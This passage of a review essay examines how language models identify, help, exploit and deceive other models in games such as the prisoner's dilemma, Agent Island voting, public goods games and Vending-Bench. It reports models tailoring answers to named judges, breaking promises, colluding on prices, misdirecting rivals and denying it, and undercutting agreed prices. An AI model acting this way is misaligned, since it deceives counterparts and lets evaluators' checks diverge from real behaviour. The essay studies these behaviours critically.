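| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A reader's habit of naming its own company can't explain the first three rows, because a reader that always gave the same answer would be wrong about two of the three big companies. The habit may explain part of Sol's result, since Sol and DeepSeek mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic".

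Identifying the exact model remained difficult, especially if it was new. Opus 5.5 named the correct model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 was correct on one of 1,792 texts by those newer models. The readers usually named an older model from the same company instead, so a model that relied on such a guess could underestimate its opponent.

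Some models also write like another company's models. The three best readers each attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output. If Claude is more generous to players it takes for copies of itself, it could be more generous to Kimi K3 too.

A company's models seem to keep a similar style from one version to the next. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system built to trace texts to model families was right 74 percent of the time even when both the kind of text and the model's version had changed. Opus 5.5 also recognised the company behind two models released after it.

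In all of these tests, models were asked directly to identify the author, and the tests with the newest models used whole stories and articles. A player in So Long Sucker sees short messages about coloured chips and also has to play the game. The results therefore show that some models could often identify an opponent's company from enough of the opponent's writing, but not that models do this during a game.

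### Help for a weaker partner

Choi and colleagues also tested how models behave when told the other model's name. In one experiment, a sender model read a maths problem, restated it and explained how to solve it without giving the answer. A solver model then saw only the explanation and had to produce the answer. The prompt either gave the sender the solver's name or called it "another agent". Four senders and six solvers worked on 100 problems, with three runs of each combination.

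The name helped weaker solvers most. The accuracy of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B rose by up to 10 percent, while that of Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 hardly changed, perhaps because strong solvers had little room to improve. Senders also helped more when explaining to themselves or to a model from the same family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations, however, worked about equally well with and without the name.

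The paper suggests that senders knew which solvers were weak and wrote more structured explanations for them. In one of its examples, though, the sender also stated the answer. The problem was to find the probability of rolling a total of 16 with three dice. When o4-mini knew it was helping Mistral, it worked out that there were 6 favourable outcomes and finished with "6/216". For the unnamed agent, it left the last steps undone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from senders breaking the rule against giving the answer away.

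The prompt also told senders to consider the solver's capabilities and characteristics, which they could hardly do when the solver was described only as "another agent". The experiment shows that models can use what they know about a partner when told to, but it doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted. It would have been useful to also give senders a false name for the solver. If o4-mini had done the arithmetic for DeepSeek R1 labelled as Mistral, as it did for Mistral itself, the name would clearly have been responsible.

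A model needs some knowledge of a player's weakness to either teach or exploit that player. Here the model used its knowledge to help its partner, because helping was its job. A seller who knew that Mistral was bad at arithmetic could use the same knowledge to hide a high price in a complicated discount.

### Writing for a named judge

In another experiment, a player model answered each of 100 questions twice. One prompt named the model that would judge the answer, and the other called the judge "Anonymous". The judge then chose the answer it preferred. The paper divides the wins for answers written for the named judge by the wins for those written for "Anonymous", so a ratio above 1 means that knowing the name helped.

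Most of the ratios were above 1. The clearest exception was DeepSeek, which had a ratio of 0.63 when it wrote for itself. The formula in the appendix counts ties as losses for the named version, so the ratios may understate how much a name helped. With 100 questions and no ties, ratios between about 0.67 and 1.5 could also easily arise by chance, so the overall tendency is better evidence than any single pair of models.

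Choi and colleagues describe this as models tailoring their answers to a particular judge's preferences. In their examples, o4-mini preferred detailed answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model gave more detail when told that o4-mini was judging, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 gave less and lost. This could reflect knowledge of o4-mini's preferences or a response to having any named judge. Separating these explanations would have required giving players the wrong judge's name and checking whether the advantage disappeared. A third experiment, on getting round safety rules, found no clear overall benefit from giving a model the other model's name.

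The result matters for honesty because a model that knows its evaluator's preferences could satisfy the evaluator and behave differently elsewhere. Writing a more detailed answer to please a judge isn't deceptive in itself. Fernando had a similar worry about safety testing, but here the model would be responding to the evaluator's taste rather than the evaluator's strength.

### Names the model has never seen

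A name can convey a reputation only if the model has learned that name. In an example from Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as an option on the grounds that no such model had come out. When asked who they were, nine of their ten models could correctly name their own family, but they often couldn't give their exact model names. The tenth, GLM-4.5, called itself Claude half the time. This complicates Long and Teplica's public goods game, which relied on models recognizing their exact names.

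A model may infer something about an opponent's ability from its name, even if the name is unfamiliar. Some of the models in Bai and colleagues' study treated "mini" and "flash" as signs of a less capable model, and GLM inferred that "flash" might mean more speed but less depth. Some names, such as Qwen3 32B, include the number of parameters. Inferences from names may be wrong, since a new "mini" model can be stronger than an old flagship.

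A model with internet access could look up an opponent released after the model's training cutoff, and might find the opponent's test scores and known weaknesses. Without a search tool, it would have to rely on clues in the opponent's name and on how the opponent writes and plays.

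## Learning about an opponent from its moves: tests with programmed players

A model that can't tell which model it is facing can still learn from its opponent's moves. Experimenters study this with scripted opponents, which are programs that play by fixed rules. Because the experimenters know the rules, they can work out the best response and how many points a model missed by playing differently.

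The most useful program for studying exploitation cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player does. How often a model defects against this program is the most direct measure of whether it exploits a player that never retaliates.

Tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator both cooperate every round with a partner who cooperates, so a model can't distinguish them until it defects and sees the response. With the usual payoffs, one defection against tit-for-tat loses the model a point overall, because it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 twice. Against the unconditional cooperator, every defection gains two points. But against grim trigger, which defects for the rest of the game after a single defection, the model gains two points once and then loses two in every remaining round. A model that never defects may therefore have no tendency to exploit its partner,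 or may never have had evidence that it could.

### How five early models treated a cooperator

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models from 2022 and 2023 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against three programs. These models are long out of date, but the paper reports a separate result for every pairing. The table shows how often each model defected against each program.

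| Model | Program always cooperates | Program defects once, then cooperates | Program always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 2 defected against nearly everyone, while Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 defected in nine rounds out of ten against the three opponents that never defected (the cooperative program, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002) and in at most four against anyone else, which is close to what Fernando suspected of Gemini. By contrast, GPT-4, the strongest of the five, always cooperated with opponents that never defected and defected in at least seven rounds against the others. All these rates are multiples of 10 percent, as they would be if each pairing played a single game, so they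 are weak evidence about any one model.

In this version, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points per round, and defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 10. GPT-4 always cooperated with the unconditional cooperator, so it scored 80 points when it could have scored 100. It might have been avoiding retaliation, since one defection against tit-for-tat would have lost it six points overall. But it also cooperated in the tenth and final round, when nobody could retaliate, so avoiding retaliation can't be the whole explanation.

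GPT-4 cooperated in the first round against the program that defected once, got nothing, and then defected nine times while the program kept cooperating. Akata and colleagues wondered whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that the program was cooperating again. They told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and it defected in every round. When they told it instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating. GPT-4 could evidently exploit a harmless opponent, and whether it did so depended partly on the prompt's explanation of the opponent's behaviour.

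### Tournaments and the reasons models gave

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. Each tournament had five phases, and players with higher scores had more copies in the next phase.

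None of the ten programs always cooperated, so Payne and Alloui-Cros looked at what models did after defecting against a player who had just cooperated. With a 10 percent chance of the match ending, GPT-4o mini went back to cooperating 33 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 percent. With a 25 percent chance, GPT-4o mini did so 56 percent of the time and Gemini 13 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless and Machiavellian.

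A second defection isn't necessarily exploitation, though. Many of the programs answer a defection with one of their own, and a player who expects this gets 1 point by defecting again and 0 by cooperating. Gemini also rarely defected after a round of mutual cooperation, cooperating again at least 98 percent of the time in both of these tournaments.

When the chance of the match ending rose to 75 percent, Gemini cooperated in only 2 percent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96 percent. Gemini's choice makes sense if it wanted points. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the match ends with probability *p* after each round, so that it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns 3/*p* points, and defecting throughout earns

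5 + (1/*p* − 1)

When a match has a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, cooperating earns 12 points on average and defecting earns 8. At 75 percent, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3. By the end of the 75 percent tournament, copies of Gemini held 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini had none. Gemini adapted to the rules more than to any opponent, because three quarters of the matches ended before it had seen a single move.

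In the last tournament, Gemini played against GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two programs. It cooperated in 92.5 percent of its moves, up from 85.2 percent in the comparable tournament with all ten programs. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more because it realised that its opponents weren't simple automatons. If they are right, Gemini's view of how capable its opponents were changed its behaviour.

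The paper's figures support a simpler explanation, that Gemini kept nearly the same policy but cooperated more often because its opponents did. After mutual cooperation, Gemini cooperated 99.2 percent of the time in both tournaments. Its cooperation rate after each of the other outcomes changed by less than seven percentage points, and not always upwards. But the other two models cooperated in about 96 percent of their moves, so mutual cooperation occurred more often.

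The models also wrote a short reason for each of almost 32,000 moves. Two other models classified a tenth of these reasons and labelled about three quarters of that sample, for both Gemini and the OpenAI models, as thinking about the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros use this category broadly, for anything from "they defected, so I will defect" to a guess that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat. A model can guess an opponent's rule without judging its ability. Tit-for-tat, for example, is one of the simplest programs and one of the hardest to exploit.

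### When the program changes its rule

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a much larger collection of 240 programs. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, and every pairing played 20 times. Models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative programs and moved towards defection against hostile ones. This suggests that the models mostly reciprocated and seldom exploited programs that would have let them, although Singh and colleagues don't report how often models defected against the program that always cooperates.

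They also had programs switch to a different rule partway through a game. In their table, models took 3.7 rounds to adapt, compared with 5.4 for ten human players. This fits the abstract's claim that models rival or surpass people, but contradicts the introduction's claim that the models adapt more slowly.

The measure is also doubtful because it counts the rounds a player takes to recover its old level of cooperation after the switch, and a player whose partner has started defecting for good shouldn't return to that level. The payoffs in the same table don't fit the game's rules. Against programs that kept the same rule, models supposedly cooperated in 81.4 percent of moves and averaged 4.25 points. A player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points, even if the opponent cooperates every time. The study is therefore weak evidence about who adapts faster.

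### Finding a pattern in rock-paper-scissors

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model may see that it could exploit its opponent and choose not to. Rock-paper-scissors is a cleaner test of whether a model can recognise a weakness, because one player's win is the other's loss and cooperating gains nothing. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* compared how 411 people and four models played against 15 exploitable programs. Each model played every program 20 times. Some programs followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Others searched for patterns in the opponent's play to counter them.

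Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 beat the fixed patterns more often than people did, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. People who kept playing eventually won about as often. Every group did little better than chance against the most complicated fixed pattern, and all of them did worse against the programs that adapted.

GPT-OSS 120B, which did well in Fernando's short games and badly in his long ones, won less and less as the rounds went on. The paper suggests it couldn't make good use of a long history. The same weakness might explain some of its losses in So Long Sucker, where the record of moves and messages also grows with every turn.

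The researchers had a language model repeatedly write and revise small programs that predicted each player's next move. The simplest accurate programs for people and for GPT-OSS counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the Gemini models kept a table of what the opponent played after each of its previous moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even more detailed table. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, the simple count can't predict its next move because all three are equally common, but the Gemini table can. The programs also tracked which moves had succeeded. They are hypotheses that fit the choices well, and don't show what the models or the people were actually doing.

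### Knowing an opponent's rule and using it

An experimenter can give the model its opponent's rule, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the opponent's moves. *GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) did this with two-player card games in which players bet chips on hidden cards. The games were newly generated, so a model was unlikely to have memorised a good strategy. Three models wrote complete playing programs for 20 of the games. Other models then played the same deals against these programs, with or without the program's rules in the prompt.

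Disclosure improved the models' results by an average of 0.72 chips a game (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best response to each program. They scored the models' play on a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best).

| Model | Gain from disclosure, chips per game (95% interval) | Score with rules hidden | Score with rules disclosed |
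|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.53) | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 (−0.23 to 2.08) | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 (−0.55 to 1.53) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet exploited the programs almost perfectly once they knew the rules, while Llama's score didn't improve. But the intervals across all 20 games are wide, and Shadarevian and colleagues found no clear evidence that disclosing the rules helped strong models more than weak ones.

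The models played each deal with no memory of earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have discovered the rules themselves. It also gave them far more information than a description of the opponent's ability would.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies models that have to work out an opponent's rule from its moves. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games with two possible moves. The opponent chose between them with fixed probabilities that the model didn't know. Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to estimate these probabilities from the numbers inside the model just before it moved. They call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief.

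The probe's estimates were more accurate than the ones the models stated when asked. Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own moves in about 95 percent of games. Llama got only about a third of the way from random play to perfect play.

The models therefore didn't use the information well when choosing moves. Changing their internal numbers to represent a different opponent shifted their play in the expected direction in only about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt affected their choices much more but didn't reliably earn them more points. The models were also biased towards particular action letters, and their estimates responded less and less to new evidence as the game went on.

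"Belief" overstates what the probe found. For this kind of opponent, a tool that worked directly from the game record did almost as well as the probe, which read the model's internal numbers, because the estimate is close to a simple count of past moves. A player who counted the opponent's moves and chose the best reply would usually have outscored these models.

This seems to conflict with GPT-5.4's near-perfect use of disclosed rules, but Sobotka and colleagues used smaller and older models and told them to answer with only a single letter. A model that can reason at length before it moves may be better at using what it knows to make a good choice.

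### A different model brings different moves

Programmed players follow the same rules against every opponent, but language models differ greatly from one another in how they play. In the 25-model survey *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The survey also recorded how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated or defected in the previous round.

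| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These rates show how much a reciprocating model's behaviour can change without any change in its policy. If the opponent cooperates in a share *q* of rounds, a model that cooperates with probability *a* after cooperation and *b* after defection will cooperate at a rate of about

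*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)

For Gemini 3 Flash, *a* is 0.836 and *b* is 0.003. It would cooperate 75 percent of the time with an opponent that cooperated in 90 percent of rounds, and 9 percent of the time with one that cooperated in 10 percent. The calculation doesn't include an estimate of the opponent's ability.

Fernando's mirror matches also used Gemini 3 Flash, but in a different game, So Long Sucker. Even so, a model that returns cooperation and almost never forgives could easily seem friendly to its copies and hostile to models that broke or lost track of agreements.

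The survey's models didn't all face the same opponents. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, faced only programs and played one game for each combination. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. GPT-5 Nano's opponents can't explain its low cooperation rate, since it hardly ever cooperated even after they did. The paper also reports that Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and larger Claude models about 70 percent, and attributes the gap to the larger models' greater capacity. But most Claude models reciprocate, so some of that gap may come from Haiku models having met less cooperative opponents.

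### When the partner keeps changing

Reciprocity also depends on playing the same partner again, because a stranger hasn't made a move to copy. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict between private and shared gain. In a single round with no further arrangement, both large and small models consistently defected.

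Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Players could face the same partner repeatedly, meet new partners whose past games they could see, let a mediator with a published plan move for them, or sign contracts that paid players for particular moves. Contracts and mediators worked best. They found that cooperation based on repetition "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary".

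A record of past games is harder to use than a partner's last move. A new partner who defected last time may have been cheating someone or punishing a cheat, and to tell which, the player has to check who the partner's opponent was. A player who treats all past defectors alike will also punish those who enforce cooperation. Most of the models' written reasons referred at least partly to their own payoffs, which suggests that they cooperated when they expected to benefit.

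If a model plays the same partner throughout the mirror matches but a series of strangers in the mixed games, it may cooperate less in the mixed games even if all the players are equally able. An experiment that compares the two has to account for this effect of changing partners.

### Skill at exploiting and willingness to exploit

Stronger models are better at exploiting an opponent's weaknesses when the only goal is to win. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 found patterns that GPT-OSS missed, and GPT-5.4 made full use of rules that did not help Llama. The exploited programs lost because they were predictable. The games did not involve trust, so exploiting these programs was no more dishonest than setting a chess trap that an opponent always falls for.

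No such trend appears in games where exploitation means betraying a cooperator. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected after its opponent cooperated, while Opus 4.6 did so 7 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48 percent of moves, far more than the small GPT-5 models. If anything, the most capable models in the survey were less likely to betray a partner who had just cooperated, but they were the ones that played only against programs.

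The frontier models also differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves in every earlier round but never in the tenth, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Both models can presumably work out that defecting in the last round is safe, so the difference is more likely to come from their inclinations than from their ability to recognize this. Instructions also matter. Shadarevian and colleagues told their models to win as many chips as possible, and a model given the same instruction in a prisoner's dilemma might treat a cooperator quite differently.

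The survey's programs included one that always cooperates, but the published rates combine that program with every other opponent. A partner who has just cooperated may still retaliate next time, so these rates don't show what models do once they have learned that a partner never retaliates. The round-by-round data are public and could provide better evidence by showing whether models that defected once against the unconditional cooperator went on defecting.

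## Mixed groups of models: votes, shared funds and markets

When two different models play each other, both can adapt, so it is harder to tell who is responding to whom than in games against programs. Researchers have tested different models together in a voting game, a game about a shared fund and a simulated market for snacks and drinks. Most of these experiments identified the players to one another only by number or pseudonym, so differences in how they treated each other must have come from what the others wrote and did, or from similarities between the models.

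### Voting for a model from one's own company

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) ran 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*, using 49 models. Seven different models play each game. In each of five rounds, every player picks another to talk to privately, all of them argue publicly for staying in, and then they vote one player out. The five eliminated players choose the winner from the remaining two, so a player has to survive the votes without making enemies of the players who will choose the winner.

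The best player, GPT-5.5, won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent. Seven equally good players would each win 14 percent. Murphy also found that eliminated players favoured finalists from their own provider, the company that made the model, by 8.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8).

Simply counting votes for the same company would have been misleading. Suppose 70 percent of voters from every company prefer an OpenAI finalist because OpenAI's models play well. OpenAI voters would then support their own company 70 percent of the time without any favouritism. To avoid this mistake, Murphy used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result:

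*y* = α + β*s* + error

Here *y* is 1 if a voter chose a particular finalist and 0 if not, and *s* is 1 if the voter and the finalist come from the same company. Each company has its own α, the chance that one of its finalists gets the vote of another company's model. β is the amount added to that chance when the voter and the finalist come from the same company. In the example, α is 0.7 for OpenAI and β is 0. Murphy used only finals between models from different companies and allowed for votes within a game being related.

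The regression controls for how popular each company's finalists are, but not for which of its models reached the final. OpenAI's o4-mini lost all 30 of its games, so OpenAI finalists differ greatly in quality. The missing control would distort the result if voters met their own company's best models more often than its weak ones, which could happen because the pool of models changed over time. The comparison group also includes voters from the other finalist's company. If they favour their own company's finalist, β overstates the difference between a voter from the finalist's company and a neutral one.

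The preference, estimated separately for each company, was 15.7 points for OpenAI, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic. Only OpenAI's is clearly different from zero. The Google and xAI estimates are too imprecise to distinguish no preference from one as large as OpenAI's, although Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists.

### Favouritism without names

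The game gave each player a label such as PXBB, so the voters didn't know which models they were choosing between, and their preference can't have come from the models' names. No model ever played with an exact copy of itself.

Voters might have recognised a relative's writing style, but this may not be the main cause of their preference. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the newest Claude models were much better than GPT-6.1 Sol at naming the company behind a text. If recognition were the main cause, one might expect Anthropic's models to show the strongest preference. Among Murphy's models, they showed the weakest. The comparison is loose because Murphy's models were older, and a model that recognises its relatives needn't favour them.

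A simpler explanation is that models from one company have similar training and so judge alike, and a voter may prefer the kind of speech it would have made itself. Similar models may also reach agreements more easily in private talks, and an eliminated player may then reward an old ally.

One game that Murphy prints shows how hard it is to interpret similar wording. In the third round, PXBB and XTFR used almost the same words to warn against players who kept asking who had allied with whom. QSZX called this "coordination pretending to be principle", and another player found the argument convincing. The remaining three voted QSZX out. PXBB and XTFR later met in the final, and PXBB won. PXBB had already told everyone that the two had agreed on this rule, so their similar wording may reflect that agreement rather than show that both models came from the same company.

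The published logs include the private talks, the voters' reasons and the real model names, so other researchers could test these explanations. They could have fresh copies of the voters read only the final speeches, so that earlier alliances could not affect the vote. They could then have another model reword the speeches, which would remove most stylistic clues but keep the arguments.

Whatever its cause, the preference makes similarity a more plausible explanation for what happened in the mirror matches in So Long Sucker, since models with a common origin seem able to favour one another without seeing any names. The preference also complicates Murphy's ranking, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing, though Murphy acknowledges that it might.

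### Five players and a shared fund

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a public goods game with five players, who each received 20 tokens per round. For each token a player contributed, all five players received 0.32 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.68. In some games, one player was a manager who could see what each of the others contributed and could spend tokens to punish or reward them. Each token the manager spent lowered or raised the other player's earnings by three. Some groups elected their manager every five rounds. The researchers prompted all the players to maximise their own earnings and, except in experiments about names, called them "Agent 0", "Agent 1" and so on.

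The paper counts a player as cooperating whenever it contributes anything, so a player who gives 1 token out of 20 in every round has a cooperation rate of 100 percent. Average contributions are more informative, and the table shows them for groups without a manager, each made up of five copies of the same model. Two experiments included the silent version.

| Model | Silent, first experiment | Silent, second experiment | Public and private messages |
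|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 5.6 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

The two silent columns describe the same game, yet Gemini gave less than half as much the second time. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 55.5 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from 64 to 97 percent. Each condition had only two to five games, and Seyedin and colleagues don't report how much the results varied. If Gemini had behaved this differently towards copies and strangers, we might have mistaken the difference for an effect of the opponent.

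Communication made a large difference to most models. Grok's copies gave almost nothing in silence and 19 tokens each when they could talk. Talking alone raised Grok's cooperation rate from 16 percent to 95 percent, and the rate reached 100 percent when a manager could also punish it. The paper credits management for the rise from 16 to 100 percent, but players in the games with managers could also talk. Qwen's copies reached 62 percent by talking and between 56 and 76 percent when they also had a manager, so management had little or no clear effect on either model.

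### Qwen among other models

Qwen's behaviour changed most when it was grouped with other models. In groups of five different models with an elected manager, Qwen gave an average of 19.0 tokens. The cooperation rate in these groups was 99 or 100 percent for all six combinations of models that Seyedin and colleagues tried.

Qwen didn't know which models it was playing with, but it could read their messages and see how much they had contributed in total. The fund was small when it played with copies of itself, which often broke their promises, and large when it played with other models. If Qwen roughly matched what the group contributed, that would explain both results even if it never estimated the others' ability. The manager's power to punish could also have mattered. Keeping all 20 tokens gains a player 13.6, but a manager who spends 5 tokens on punishing that player takes away 15, so even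 a selfish player should contribute if it expects that punishment.

Removing the manager lowered cooperation to between 80.5 and 90 percent in the five mixed groups that included Qwen, while the one without it stayed at 99.5 percent. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can keep one defector cooperating but not two, partly because four copies of Claude kept a single Qwen cooperating almost all the time.

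One of their own results contradicts this. Qwen was the only model they class as a defector in the group with Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini, but the group's cooperation rate was only 85.5 percent. If the other four gave something in every round, Qwen gave in only 27.5 percent of rounds. Perhaps playing with four Claudes made Qwen cooperate more than playing with four different models did, but two games per group are too few to be sure.

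The study measures deception by comparing what players promise with what they give. It flags a promise if the difference is more than 5 tokens or 25 percent of the promised amount, whether or not anyone believed the promise. GPT-4o-mini turned vague promises into numbers, so that a "high" contribution meant about 17.5 tokens.

By this measure, Qwen broke 20.3 percent of its promises to its own copies when they had no manager and could talk both publicly and privately. In the group with four Claudes, players broke 2 percent of all promises. Even if Qwen broke all of these and made a fifth of the promises, its rate would have been 10 percent. Qwen seems to have been more honest with the Claudes, perhaps only because it was contributing nearly everything and so had no low contributions to hide.

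The rate was 12.4 percent when Qwen played with Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini. Under the same assumption about who made the promises, either Qwen broke well over half of its own or the other models broke some of theirs too. The paper doesn't give separate rates for each model in these groups, so we can't tell which ones became less honest when grouped with Qwen.

### Working for another model

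Seyedin and colleagues also put a permanent manager in charge of four copies of a different model, with two games for each pairing.

| Manager | Workers | Workers' cooperation rate | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95% | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 92.5% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91.2% | 13.4 |
| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 |

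Qwen's copies cooperated more under all three of these managers than under a Qwen manager. The managers spent nothing on punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings, so their influence must have come from the threat of punishment or from their messages and contributions.

Claude gave 10 tokens with Qwen as manager, half as much as it gave under Grok. It also gave 10 to silent copies of itself, so half of its tokens may simply be what it gives when nobody proposes more. The lower amount under Qwen may therefore not show a strong model withholding effort from a weak one, even though Qwen was the least effective manager in the study's rankings. GPT-4o gave about the same amount to its copies whether or not they talked.

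### What the players heard about each other

Groups of copies read that the other players were AI systems like them, humans, a mixture, or unknown. Five of the six models cooperated between 96 and 100 percent of the time in every version. Qwen's rate ranged from 88.5 percent when the others were unknown to 96.5 percent when they were described as human. Seyedin and colleagues report that revealing the real model names in mixed groups also changed nothing, and they conclude that beliefs about other players don't drive the models' behaviour. However, the study measured only how the players responded to what the prompt told them, not what they believed about one another.

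These tests could have detected a large fall in cooperation but hardly any increase, since the rates were already close to 100 percent. They could also have missed changes in how much the players gave, because a player who goes from giving 20 tokens to giving 5 still counts as cooperating. In Long and Teplica's public goods game, a name sometimes changed contributions by several points out of 10.

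Qwen's result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Its copies cooperated at most 76 percent of the time in the earlier games with managers, but at least 88.5 percent of the time in these games, which supposedly added only a statement about the opponents. Either the presence of a statement mattered more than its content, or the results vary by more than 12 percentage points between experiments.

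The paper makes a stronger claim about elections, that only mixed groups replace their managers. Groups made up of copies of one model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. But if the four replacements had fallen at random among the 75 elections, all four would have been in mixed groups about 16 percent of the time.

Private messages would be a better place to look for unequal treatment, because a player can promise different things to different partners. When the manager received a salary, Claude and Qwen each made more than 20 private offers per 100 turns, often promising rewards for votes. Players fulfilled only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace through the whole study. The paper counts offers by sender but not by recipient, so it doesn't show whether any model made worse promises to weaker models or broke more of its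 promises to them.

### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has put models into more direct competition. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. The table gives average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), based on six solo games per model and four games with all three models.

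| Model | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Sol made $5,193 more than Opus when each had the street to itself, and finished $2,436 ahead when they competed. So it didn't need to exploit Opus, the weaker business partner, to finish ahead.

The models have nevertheless colluded and deceived one another in many of these games. In early 2026, according to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 asked the same of each rival, at least in this agreement. The players had codenames, and Inc. reports that GPT-5.2 was "Owen Johnson".

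Opus also deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. When competitors badly needed stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup. This was hard bargaining with players in trouble, but they were not necessarily weak players, and a strong model with an empty machine might have paid just as much.

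In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew the other players were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms. The models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified.

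This was deception, since Sol made a promise, broke it at once and took its rivals' customers. But Sol didn't target one rival, because a retail price affects every competitor on the street, and it undercut both Opus and Kimi. Sol finished with about $7,400, while Opus and Kimi finished with about $7,000 and $3,200, according to TechFeed.

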